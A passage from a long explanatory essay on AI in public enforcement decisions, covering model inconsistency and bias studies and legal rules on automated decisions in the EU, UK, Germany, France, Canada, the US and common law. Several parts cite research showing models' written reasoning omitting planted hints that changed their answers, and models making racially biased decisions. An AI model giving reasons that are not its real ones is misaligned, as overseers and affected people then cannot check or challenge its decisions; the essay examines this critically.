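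Models have been less consistent where the law doesn't settle the answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of 2024 to decide 500 hard disputes from real cases. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes picked the other side, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could also lead a model to a very different conclusion.

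Running the model several times can reduce the first problem. Suppose a model recommends an ankle tag in 80% of its runs on a bail file and a milder measure in 20%. If the authority runs it once per person, two people with identical files will get different measures 32% of the time. If the authority runs it nine times per person and takes the majority recommendation, it will choose the tag about 98% of the time, and the two people will get different measures only about 4% of the time. The more consistent choice can still be wrong, and it can still depend on how the officer worded the notes, because all nine runs read the same notes.

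An authority can't assume which way a model is biased, so it has to test the model on files like its own. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models were more likely to convict imaginary defendants, and to sentence them to death, if they spoke African American English. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested newer models on job applications in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Simple instructions to avoid bias worked in simplified tests but failed once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Public bias tests on enforcement files are lacking for the leading models of late 2026.

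A model's written reasons need checking too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, as Florida's officers did each time they wrote down nine. But an auditor can rerun a model without a suspicious sentence in its file, and can't repeat an officer's decision that way.

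### Positions between a ban and a free hand

Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) calls for a ban on predictive policing, and *Automating Injustice* (2021), by the criminal justice organisation Fair Trials, makes a similar demand. Both organisations object that the systems learn from the records of discriminatory policing, which is a serious problem for scores built on drug arrests. But a ban would not deal with the officers who produced those records, who would go on predicting by instinct who is dangerous.

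At the other end of the debate, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US agencies could lawfully let machine-learning systems make many decisions. Congress may delegate power only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. They argue that a learning algorithm can meet this requirement because its objective must be stated mathematically, which is more precise than many statutes. Due process requires weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden of better procedures, and an accurate algorithm can fare well under that test. Officials still choose the objective and remain accountable for it.

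This argument is convincing about what American law can accommodate, at least for the programs they had in mind. It does not show that delegation is wise, since a precise objective can still be a bad one, for example if the formula leaves out the burden on the man. The argument also applies less well to language models, because an agency instructs them in ordinary words, and no formula specifies how they will interpret "proportionate".

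In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) considers whether accuracy, participation, individual reasons or wider social effects could justify giving people a general right to have a human make decisions about them, and concludes that none does. He instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

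A risk score is calibrated in the narrow statistical sense if, for example, 60% of the people with a 60% score go on to offend. A calibrated score can still leave one group worse off. Suppose "high" means a 60% risk and "low" a 20% risk in two districts of 1,000 people each. In the north 500 people score high, and in the south 200 do. Of those who will not offend, the system labels 33% as high risk in the north (200 of 600) but only 11% in the south (80 of 720). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable unless the groups offend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* accordingly presents models that meet "at least one definition of fairness". A court enforcing Huq's right would have to choose which definition to apply. The right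 also helps most with predictions, and even an accurate prediction does not determine which measure to use.

Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, argues that whether AI should have discretion depends on the type of decision. For example, a city has to decide which fruit sellers to inspect, and whether to fine or close a shop where it finds rotten fruit. Covilla would let AI choose which shops to inspect, because that choice depends on patterns and does not affect the owners' rights. Covilla would not let AI choose the sanction, which may affect those rights. Covilla would also have humans choose between public goals and decide every challenge to a decision.

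This distinction is useful, but it is drawn in the wrong place for policing, because choosing whom to check is harmless only if the check itself is harmless. A fruit inspector's visit takes half an hour of the owner's time. When software picks out a car, the driver can face an hour at the roadside and a search, as Alek Schott did.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, bases conditions for delegating to AI on administrative law, which legislatures have long used to control agencies that know more than they do and may pursue goals of their own. Caputo suggests that delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, some matters should be off limits, the real reasons for a decision should be required, and the public should be able to take part. The proposal concerns the governance of AI companies, but the conditions are easy to apply to fines and tags too.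 The requirement for real reasons is the hardest to meet. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's reasoning will eventually reveal more than courts ever learn from human agencies, but the experiment with hints suggests that the tools were still far from that in 2025.

Bello y Villarino describes an arrangement that reverses the usual roles. Officials make the decisions, and an AI system compares them with past practice and the law and flags any that look out of line. The person affected might then get an automatic appeal, or the official might have to give fuller reasons. This would use the system to counter the human faults that started the argument, such as the officer who writes down nine only for white drivers. But asking officials for reasons only when they disagree with the system would repeat the flaw in the Home Office's casework tool. It would be safer to run the comparison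 after each decision is final and look for patterns across hundreds of cases, while keeping the automatic appeal for people whose measure was unusually harsh.

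## Which decisions the law keeps for human officials

The law already settles parts of the division between AI and human officials. Legislators and courts have banned some systems and restricted decisions made without a human. They have also limited full automation to decisions where the law leaves no discretion, excluded software that rewrites its own rules, and set stricter requirements for systems that can do more harm. In common-law countries, older rules about discretion also apply, although judges developed them for ministers and port managers.

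### Bans on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their data. Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", not on predictions drawn from things such as their nationality, debts or type of car.

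The ban's scope depends largely on the word "solely". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain that any further information must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. A tool that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status would be illegal. A tool that rates a child as a future offender because a brother or a friend has a high score would probably be illegal too. A forecast of burglaries by district is legal because it does not assess a person, but the ban can apply if the district's score then counts against a resident. The ban does not cover predictions about companies, or about administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. The guidelines are non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so a court may disagree with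 any of this.

The Act also makes an exception for systems that police use "to support the human assessment of the involvement of a person" in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Suppose two people have discussed buying guns in a dark-web chat group and the police suspect them of planning a robbery. Officers may then use software that combines the suspects' number-plate records with forecasts of where robberies will happen.

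The European Commission's guidelines interpret this exception very broadly. In the Commission's view, a judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial may use a tool that considers age group, income and employment as well as criminal history, and an officer may use one to decide whether to change the conditions of someone's release. But the exception is about whether a person was involved in a crime, and a judge at a detention hearing also wants to know whether the person will commit another. If a man is accused of making a threat in March, facts about that threat support the accusation, but a prediction about what he will do in June may rest mostly on his age and income. The best defence of the guidelines is that the judge weighs the prediction together with the facts of the case, so the assessment doesn't rest solely on a profile, but this defence fails if the judge just adopts the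 score.

The ban also covers only "AI systems", which the Act defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. VioGén-2 uses no machine learning and has fixed cut-off points, so it may fall outside the Act altogether. This matters because simple rules can be enough to pick out people for detention, as they were on the platform in Xinjiang.

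Article 5(1)(c) also bans social scoring, which means scoring people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The guidelines give the example of a city that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents for offences like returning library books late. The ban applies even if an official also considered the case, as long as the AI's score played "a sufficiently important role in the final decision". Police scoring is exempt only if the data are relevant to the crime and the treatment is justified and proportionate under police law.

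The EU's ban on social scoring may come closer to covering the British tag review than its ban on crime prediction does. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses cameras and motion sensors to monitor migrants in a refugee camp and estimate who might abscond, and says this could be illegal social scoring if the ban's other conditions are also met. Britain is no longer in the EU, so the ban does not apply to the Home Office.

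### Limits on decisions that no human takes

Another approach is to restrict decisions made without human involvement. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) applies to police, prosecutors and other authorities that deal with crime. Under Article 11, member states must prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises those decisions and provides safeguards, including "at least the right to obtain human intervention".

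Article 11 does not permanently reserve any decision for a human. It would allow a parliament to authorise a program to impose ankle tags by itself, as long as the person wearing the tag could have an official review the case. It does prevent a police force from using such a program on its own initiative.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the equivalent for most other public bodies, such as benefits offices, and for companies. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

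An authority can try to avoid both articles by having an official sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German website on constitutional law, explains that the dispute was about whether a score can be a decision, since nobody doubted that SCHUFA produced it automatically or that refusing a loan is serious enough to count.

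The court ruled that the score itself counts as the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain the score but would be unable to, and the agency that knew how the score worked would not have to explain it.

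In SCHUFA, the court interpreted the GDPR, but Article 11 uses nearly the same words, and a court could well extend the ruling to the police. Spanish officers reportedly left VioGén's risk level unchanged about 95% of the time, and that level triggers mandatory measures. Under the court's reasoning, the risk level itself could count as the decision, even if an officer signs the form.

But a high acceptance rate does not prove that officials failed to review the score, so an accurate system with careful reviewers could also fail this test. Courts could avoid this by treating a high acceptance rate as a reason to ask what information the officials had and how long they took.

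#### Britain reverses the default

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, along with the matching rules for police. The old restrictions largely remain for significant decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations may now take other significant decisions by machine alone, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

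The police can skip even these steps if, for example, telling the person would obstruct an investigation. An officer must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Reconsidering works for a wrong fine, which the police can refund, but it is a poor safeguard for a search, because the search is over before anyone reconsiders the decision.

The Act is stricter than the European text in defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". An official's token approval is therefore no longer enough to make a decision count as human. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Britain now counts more decisions as automated, but it has also made most of them legal.

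In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving in a similar direction by rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be "a prohibition with limited exceptions". Several member states also objected, and their compromise text preserves the prohibition, according to an April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

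The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps one change from the original proposal, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make almost no difference to enforcement, because authorities don't fine or tag people under a contract. The draft leaves any matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive until later. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament did not yet have one. Article 22 stays as it is until the two agree.

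### Automation only where nobody has discretion

German law comes closest to separating bound decisions, such as a speeding fine, from discretionary ones, such as an ankle tag. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (*weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum*).

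*Ermessen* is discretion over consequences, such as whether to impose a tag. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is the latitude an authority sometimes has to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. Section 35a rules out full automation if an official would have either. A statute that sets a €100 fine for a measured speed gives officials neither, so a legislature may let a machine issue the fine.

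The rule is easy to apply and would have been useful in Australia. Under it, the word "may" in the amended law on cancelling benefits would have ended any permission for full automation. Someone would still have had to notice the word, but a lawyer reading the bill would have known to look for it.

German tax law has a way to catch unusual cases. The tax office can assess a return without any official looking at it, but the return contains a field for information that the taxpayer thinks a person should consider. If the taxpayer writes something there, an official has to look at the return. An authority that fines drivers could do the same, so that an official would review the case of a driver who reports a missing traffic sign. Some drivers would fill in the field just to cause delay, and the authority would have to accept those delays.

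Section 35a has two weaknesses. It restricts only *fully* automated decisions, so it does not apply when an official accepts recommendations without reading them. It is also an ordinary statute, so parliament can pass a later, more specific one that lets a machine exercise discretion in a particular field, and Section 35a mainly forces legislators to do this openly.

Section 35a can also block leniency. If officials may waive a fine, a program that waived fines for people in hospital would be exercising discretion, which section 35a would forbid. The legislature would have to turn the waiver into a rule before a program could grant it. A driver caring for a dying parent at home would not be covered by that rule and would still need an official who could make an exception.

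### Software that changes its own rules

Courts have also restricted what kind of software an authority may use, whoever signs the decision. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It approved the law with the reservation that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case.

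In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the EU's Court of Justice limited the use of machine learning to screen airline passengers. Under an EU directive, authorities compare passengers' booking data with "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court read "pre-determined" as excluding machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that such systems might make it impossible to find out why a passenger was flagged, which would leave the passenger unable to challenge the result in court.

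This limit applies even though a person must review every match before anyone acts on it. The court had reason to require both the limit and the review, because in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false positives. According to the European Commission's summary of the ruling, the reviewers themselves must use objective criteria to decide whether a match really concerns someone involved in terrorism or serious crime. Without those criteria, two reviewers could treat the same passenger differently, and the review might bring back the discrimination it was supposed to catch.

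In February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws from Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse large stores of their own data by computer. Hesse was using a platform from Palantir, the company behind ICE's ELITE app. The court accepted automated analysis in principle, but held that how seriously it intrudes on a person's rights depends on the amount and type of data and the power of the method. Self-learning systems and automated statements about how dangerous someone is make the intrusion especially serious. Where the intrusion is serious, police may use the analysis only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. A legislature that wants to allow analysis on weaker grounds must restrict the data or the methods.

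This sliding scale gives legislators more choice than the French and EU rulings do, but the police cannot tell from it in advance exactly which search a judge would find too broad. Hesse rewrote its law later in 2023, Bavaria passed one in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg followed in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, which brought the original case, has challenged the Bavarian law too.

These rulings are hard to apply to AI agents built on language models. Such a model does not usually change while an authority is using it, so it may not "revise" any rules in the French sense. But nobody at the authority wrote the rules it follows. The duty to explain in detail how the model works is probably the greater obstacle, because a model's written reasons may leave out what changed its answer, as the experiment with planted hints showed. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases and consults them comes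 closer to revising its own rules, even if nobody retrains it. For example, if it notes in May that men who miss appointments tend to abscond, it may recommend a tag in June that it would not have recommended in April.

### Duties that grow with the impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets duties for federal departments according to how much a decision could affect someone. It has applied since 2019, with exceptions such as national security. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department is not exempt just because a human is involved in the decision.

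The department answers a long questionnaire about the system, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. At the two lower levels, where effects are at worst moderate and reversible, a machine may decide without direct human involvement. At the two upper levels, people must intervene at specific points during the process, and the final decision "must be made by a human".

A system that scores above 50% of the maximum impact reaches the upper levels, where a person must make the final decision. But if the department has taken at least 80% of the possible mitigating steps, such as consulting experts and testing for bias, it may deduct 15% of the system's score. A system that starts at 58% would then score about 49%, and the department would no longer have to leave the final decision to a person. The steps may well improve the system, but they do not make the measure less severe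 for the person who receives it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not usually require a human to make the final decision. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. High-risk systems include tools that assess whether someone will offend or become a victim of crime. According to the European Commission, these requirements apply even to crime-prediction tools that are exempt from the ban under the exception for human assessment, and their overseers need training, competence and authority.

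Article 14 generally requires two people to separately confirm a face match from a remote camera system before anyone acts on it. But national or EU law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Those are the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a wrong match.

None of these duties applies yet. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses of this kind. The bans in Article 5 already apply, so a police force must not use the prediction tools they cover. But the Act does not yet require the force to ensure that anyone can properly oversee the tools it is allowed to use.

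#### The American test and the surveillance towers

The United States has similar safeguards, but an agency can avoid them much more easily. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to assess the impact of "high-impact" AI, train the people who use it, and give affected people a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements. AI counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal, binding or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

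Along the US border, towers made by the company Anduril scan the land with cameras. Software detects an object, estimates whether it is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. Froude reports that DHS does not treat the towers as high-impact, because "the AI merely alerts to the presence of an item". An agent decides what to do next, so on this view the alert is not a principal basis for any decision.

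DHS's reading of the memorandum is narrower than the text. DHS has a point about arrests, since an agent who drives to the spot can see whether a person or an animal is there before detaining anyone. But agents cannot watch the whole border, and Froude argues that the alerts therefore determine where armed officers go. The memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions, and sending officers is an action. It also refers to *a* principal basis, not *the* principal basis, so an alert can qualify even if an agent's judgment matters too.

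Human involvement does not justify exempting the towers, because the same reasoning would exempt nearly everything. When software flags a driver for a stop, for example, an officer also meets the driver before anyone searches the car. Lighter requirements for the towers could be justified, since Froude's reading would arguably make almost every sensor high-impact, and the towers are arguably less worrying than a face match because agents can easily check whether they have found a person.

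The classification also affects what the public can find out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify their use of some off-the-shelf commercial AI in groups, but requires them to list each high-impact use individually. The agency makes the classification itself and has an obvious interest in the result.

Canada and the United States consider the human's role at different stages. A Canadian department first assesses how a system could affect people, and if the effects could be serious, a human must make the decision. An American agency can start with the human's role, conclude from it that the system is not high-impact, and never have to show that the human's review works.

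### Discretion that an official must use

Long before computers, judges in England and other common-law countries developed two rules to stop officials from avoiding decisions. An authority may not *fetter* its discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. It also may not pass its discretion to someone else unless a statute allows it to.

The rule against fettering allows authorities to adopt policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. It applied for investment grants, but the Board refused because it never paid grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that an authority handling many applications may well develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided it will listen to anyone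 with "something new to say".

A selection rule can therefore be lawful even if it is a table or a formula, but someone must be able and willing to depart from it. The British tag tool looks vulnerable because it omits the option of ending the monitoring. If caseworkers never considered that option in practice, a person on a tag could argue that the Home Office had fettered a discretion its own policy recognises. Guidance requiring caseworkers to consider each case would help the Home Office, but not if the records showed that they never did.

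In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The decision belonged to the housing minister, but his policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The court quashed the decision because he had in effect let a colleague make it. An official who always follows the software is in much the same position, and a court could find that the official had handed over the decision even without a statute about AI. The court would need evidence that the official routinely did this, which a single signed form would not provide.

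The rule against delegation limits who may exercise a legal power. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager had suspended dockers, although the power to suspend them belonged to a local board. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect. Under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), ministers may act through their civil servants because they answer to Parliament for what those civil servants do. It is unclear whether this principle covers decisions made by a program. A minister can answer for a program's output, but *Carltona* also assumes that the minister has given the work to a suitably responsible official.

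Legislatures often specify whose decision it is when a computer makes one. British social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 1998, provided an officer is responsible for operating them, and several Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as the decision of the head of the agency. Such a clause cannot supply the thinking that the statute requires, which was missing from the unlawful Australian cancellations.

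#### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), raised the more basic question of whether a machine's output is a decision at all. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered some information into a computer, which produced a standard letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and demanded more than A$300,000 in further interest.

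The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. The officer had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision to bind the office, whatever the letter said. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to adapt as authorities automated their work, and that it was unfair for the office to send such a letter and then deny having decided anything.

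The ruling hurt Pintarich, who lost the benefit of a machine's error, but the same reasoning could help other people. If a program sent someone a notice imposing an ankle tag, and no statute treated the program's output as an official's decision, the ruling would suggest that nobody had validly imposed the tag. The authority could then hardly punish the person for taking it off. An authority that plans to rely on software therefore needs such a statute, which would also make it harder for the authority to disown a letter like the one Pintarich received.

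### Proportionality

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an authority may interfere with someone's private life only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Courts read this as requiring the measure to be proportionate, and EU law imposes a similar duty. Proportionality applies directly to the choice of measure, because a court can accept that the risk was real and still find an electronic tag unlawful.

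The proportionality test does not clearly require a human to do the weighing. In *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin' Ltd* (2007), a sex shop that had been refused a licence complained that the council had not properly considered its freedom of expression. The House of Lords held that the test was whether the refusal actually violated the shop's rights, not whether councillors had reasoned correctly. By that logic, a measure that a program chose could be proportionate even if no official had weighed its effect on people's rights.

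But the judges added that they would give more weight to the view of an authority that had considered the question. If a program picked the tag, the court would have to do more of the weighing itself. The common law separately requires officials to take relevant considerations into account, so an authority could pass the human-rights test and still lose the case. Most people who wear a tag never go to court, so if a program had picked their tags, nobody would have compared the tag with a milder measure.

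### One ankle tag under each rule

In the case of the man on bail for threatening his former partner, software reads his file and recommends an ankle tag, and the law leaves the choice to a police official. The official might study the file and agree, accept the recommendation in under a minute as in nearly every other case, or never see it because the system imposes the tag itself. For simplicity, the table treats each rule as if it applied to this case, although Canada's directive, for example, binds only federal departments.

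| Rule | Official weighs the file | Official accepts almost everything | No official looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on crime prediction | Allowed | Doubtful, because the exception requires a human assessment | Banned if the prediction rests only on his profile |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Allowed | May count as automated if courts extend SCHUFA | Prohibited unless a law authorises it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed | Probably automated, but allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards, unless it relies on sensitive data |
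| German section 35a | Not affected | Probably not affected | Prohibited |
| French ruling of 2018 | Not affected | Probably not affected | Prohibited if the software revises its own rules or nobody can explain it |
| Canadian directive, upper levels | Allowed | Allowed on paper | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | Allowed | Likely breach if the official lacks the training or authority to disagree | Likely breach if nobody oversees the system |
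| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency can deny that the system is high-impact | Agency can deny that the system is high-impact | Safeguards apply, unless waived |
| Common law | Allowed | Probably fettered | Unlawful without a statute |

Most of the rules are strict when no official reviews a decision and much weaker when an official signs it without reading it. Many real systems work in the second way. The SCHUFA ruling, the British definition of meaningful involvement and the rule against fettering are the best tools for regulating these systems, but only the rule against fettering clearly makes signing without reading unlawful. The American memorandum differs because it gives an agency more duties when it leaves out the official than when it adds one who does nothing.

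Different rules would matter if the facts were different. If nobody had accused the man of anything and the software had picked him out by his age, address and debts, the EU ban would apply even if a conscientious official had agreed with the result. If the software kept adjusting its own weights, the French ruling would forbid using it as the sole basis for the tag. A court that extended the reasoning on passenger data might forbid using it even with an official involved. If his file included a psychiatric report, the UK Act's restriction on sensitive data would probably stop the system from deciding alone.

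A legislature can also keep a decision with a person by naming who must make it. German federal police need a court order to put an electronic tag on a suspected future terrorist, except in an emergency, and a program cannot act as the court. Naming the decision-maker is simpler than defining automation, but that person may still rely on a program's output, as the judge near Seville did with VioGén's "negligible" risk rating.

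Even if the official had studied the file, the software was a fixed table, and a law authorised all of it, the tag could satisfy every rule in the table and still be unlawful. Suppose the man had no history of breaking court orders and lived 200 kilometres from his former partner. An order to stay away from her might have protected her just as well, and a court applying the test of proportionality could strike down the tag for that reason alone.

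## Reasons, appeal and liability when a machine has chosen

A court can overturn an ankle tag order as disproportionate only if the man wearing the tag brings a case. To argue it well, he needs to know that software recommended the tag, what data it used and why it did not recommend something milder. A woman the police have refused to protect needs the same information, and she may have only weeks to get it.

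### Learning that a system was used

US police can hide a flag through *parallel construction*, which means creating a second route to the evidence and presenting it in court as the only one. With a flagged car, it typically works like this:

1. An analyst at a federal agency sends local police a description of the car.
2. A local officer follows the car until the driver commits a traffic offence, such as drifting over a lane line.
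3. The officer stops the car for that offence, asks questions and looks for grounds to search it.
4. The officer's report begins with the traffic offence, so the defence, the judge and sometimes even the prosecutor never hear of the flag.

John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke of Reuters revealed in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to leave its tips out of their reports and testimony. *Dark Side* (2018), a Human Rights Watch report, describes the same practice under the names "wall stop" and "whisper stop". The Border Patrol's tips about Alek Schott and Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo led to similar stops.

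Police defend the practice as a way to protect informants and techniques, and every step after the tip may be lawful. But US courts generally exclude evidence from an illegal search unless the police also had an independent source for it. A judge who knows of only one source cannot check whether it was independent. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, but courts disagree about whether this covers evidence that would only help to challenge a search. A driver who is never charged gets no evidence from a prosecutor. Deputy Babb described the federal tip in a deposition that took place only because Schott sued.

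Requiring police to record every flag in the report of the stop would fix much of this. If the method had to stay secret, they could show it only to the judge.

Someone who does know that a machine refused them may still be unsure whether there is a decision to appeal. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case based on a real Dutch one. A restaurant owner applies online for pandemic aid and sees a page stating that she is not eligible. The page gives no reasons, nobody hears her side, and the platform does not let her correct a mistake or apply again. Many of the legal experts who considered the case thought that the page could be a decision. If a court disagreed, as the majority did over Pintarich's tax letter, she would have to get an official to make a decision before she could challenge it.

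### How a system works and why it chose this measure

An authority can explain how its system works in general without explaining why one person received a particular measure. Suppose a tool gives 60 points for a past conviction, 15 for each missed appointment and 10 for each flat battery, and recommends a fitted tag at 100 points or more. A man with one conviction, two missed appointments and two flat batteries scores 110. The list of points is a general explanation. An individual explanation would add that without the two flat batteries he would have scored 90 and could have carried a device instead. He would then know that proof that the battery was faulty could change the result.

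Even this does not justify the tag, because it explains only why his score passed the threshold of 100. The authority also owes him its reasons for tagging people above that threshold when regular reporting might be enough.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much explanation people can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The judgment (available free on BAILII) records that the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

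The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not be expected to understand them. The agency might satisfy it by telling her how different data would have changed the result, as in the example of the flat batteries. The explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling.

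If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied people an explanation if it would reveal trade secrets.

The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it helps people dealing with a benefits office more than people dealing with the police. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, the information people can request from the police does not include the logic of an automated decision, and only the preamble mentions an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if an official made the decision. This right will presumably start to matter in December 2027, when the other high-risk rules apply, and national law can make exceptions to it.

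#### A secret score at sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court demanded less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited it when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the tool's developer had not designed it for sentencing and would not disclose its "trade secret" algorithm.

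Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score if he did not know how the tool had calculated it. All seven justices ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that judges could use the score if it was not the deciding factor. They also required written warnings about the tool's limits. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices cited concerns about how the tool's risk factors correlate with race, and noted that Wisconsin had not tested the tool on the state's own population.

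Loomis could therefore see the tool's inputs and output, while CK was entitled to know how one led to the other. The ban on letting the score determine the outcome is also hard to enforce. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may well be true, since he also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, but any judge can make that claim afterwards. COMPAS also draws on the defendant's criminal file, so a judge who cites both the score and the criminal record counts some facts twice.

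Another American court was stricter in a case about disability care. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes how a contractor's secret formula cut a disabled woman's public health funding in West Virginia from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. The court found that the contractor had used no "ascertainable standards" and given no "individualized rationale". The formula set the amount of funding, whereas the judge in the Wisconsin case could give his own reasons. If that explains why the courts differed, an authority can reduce what it has to explain by having an official sign the decision.

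### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

A language model can explain a measure to each person in an individual letter at almost no cost, so people may soon receive plenty of reasons. The letters may still leave out what determined the measure, as the experiment with planted hints showed.

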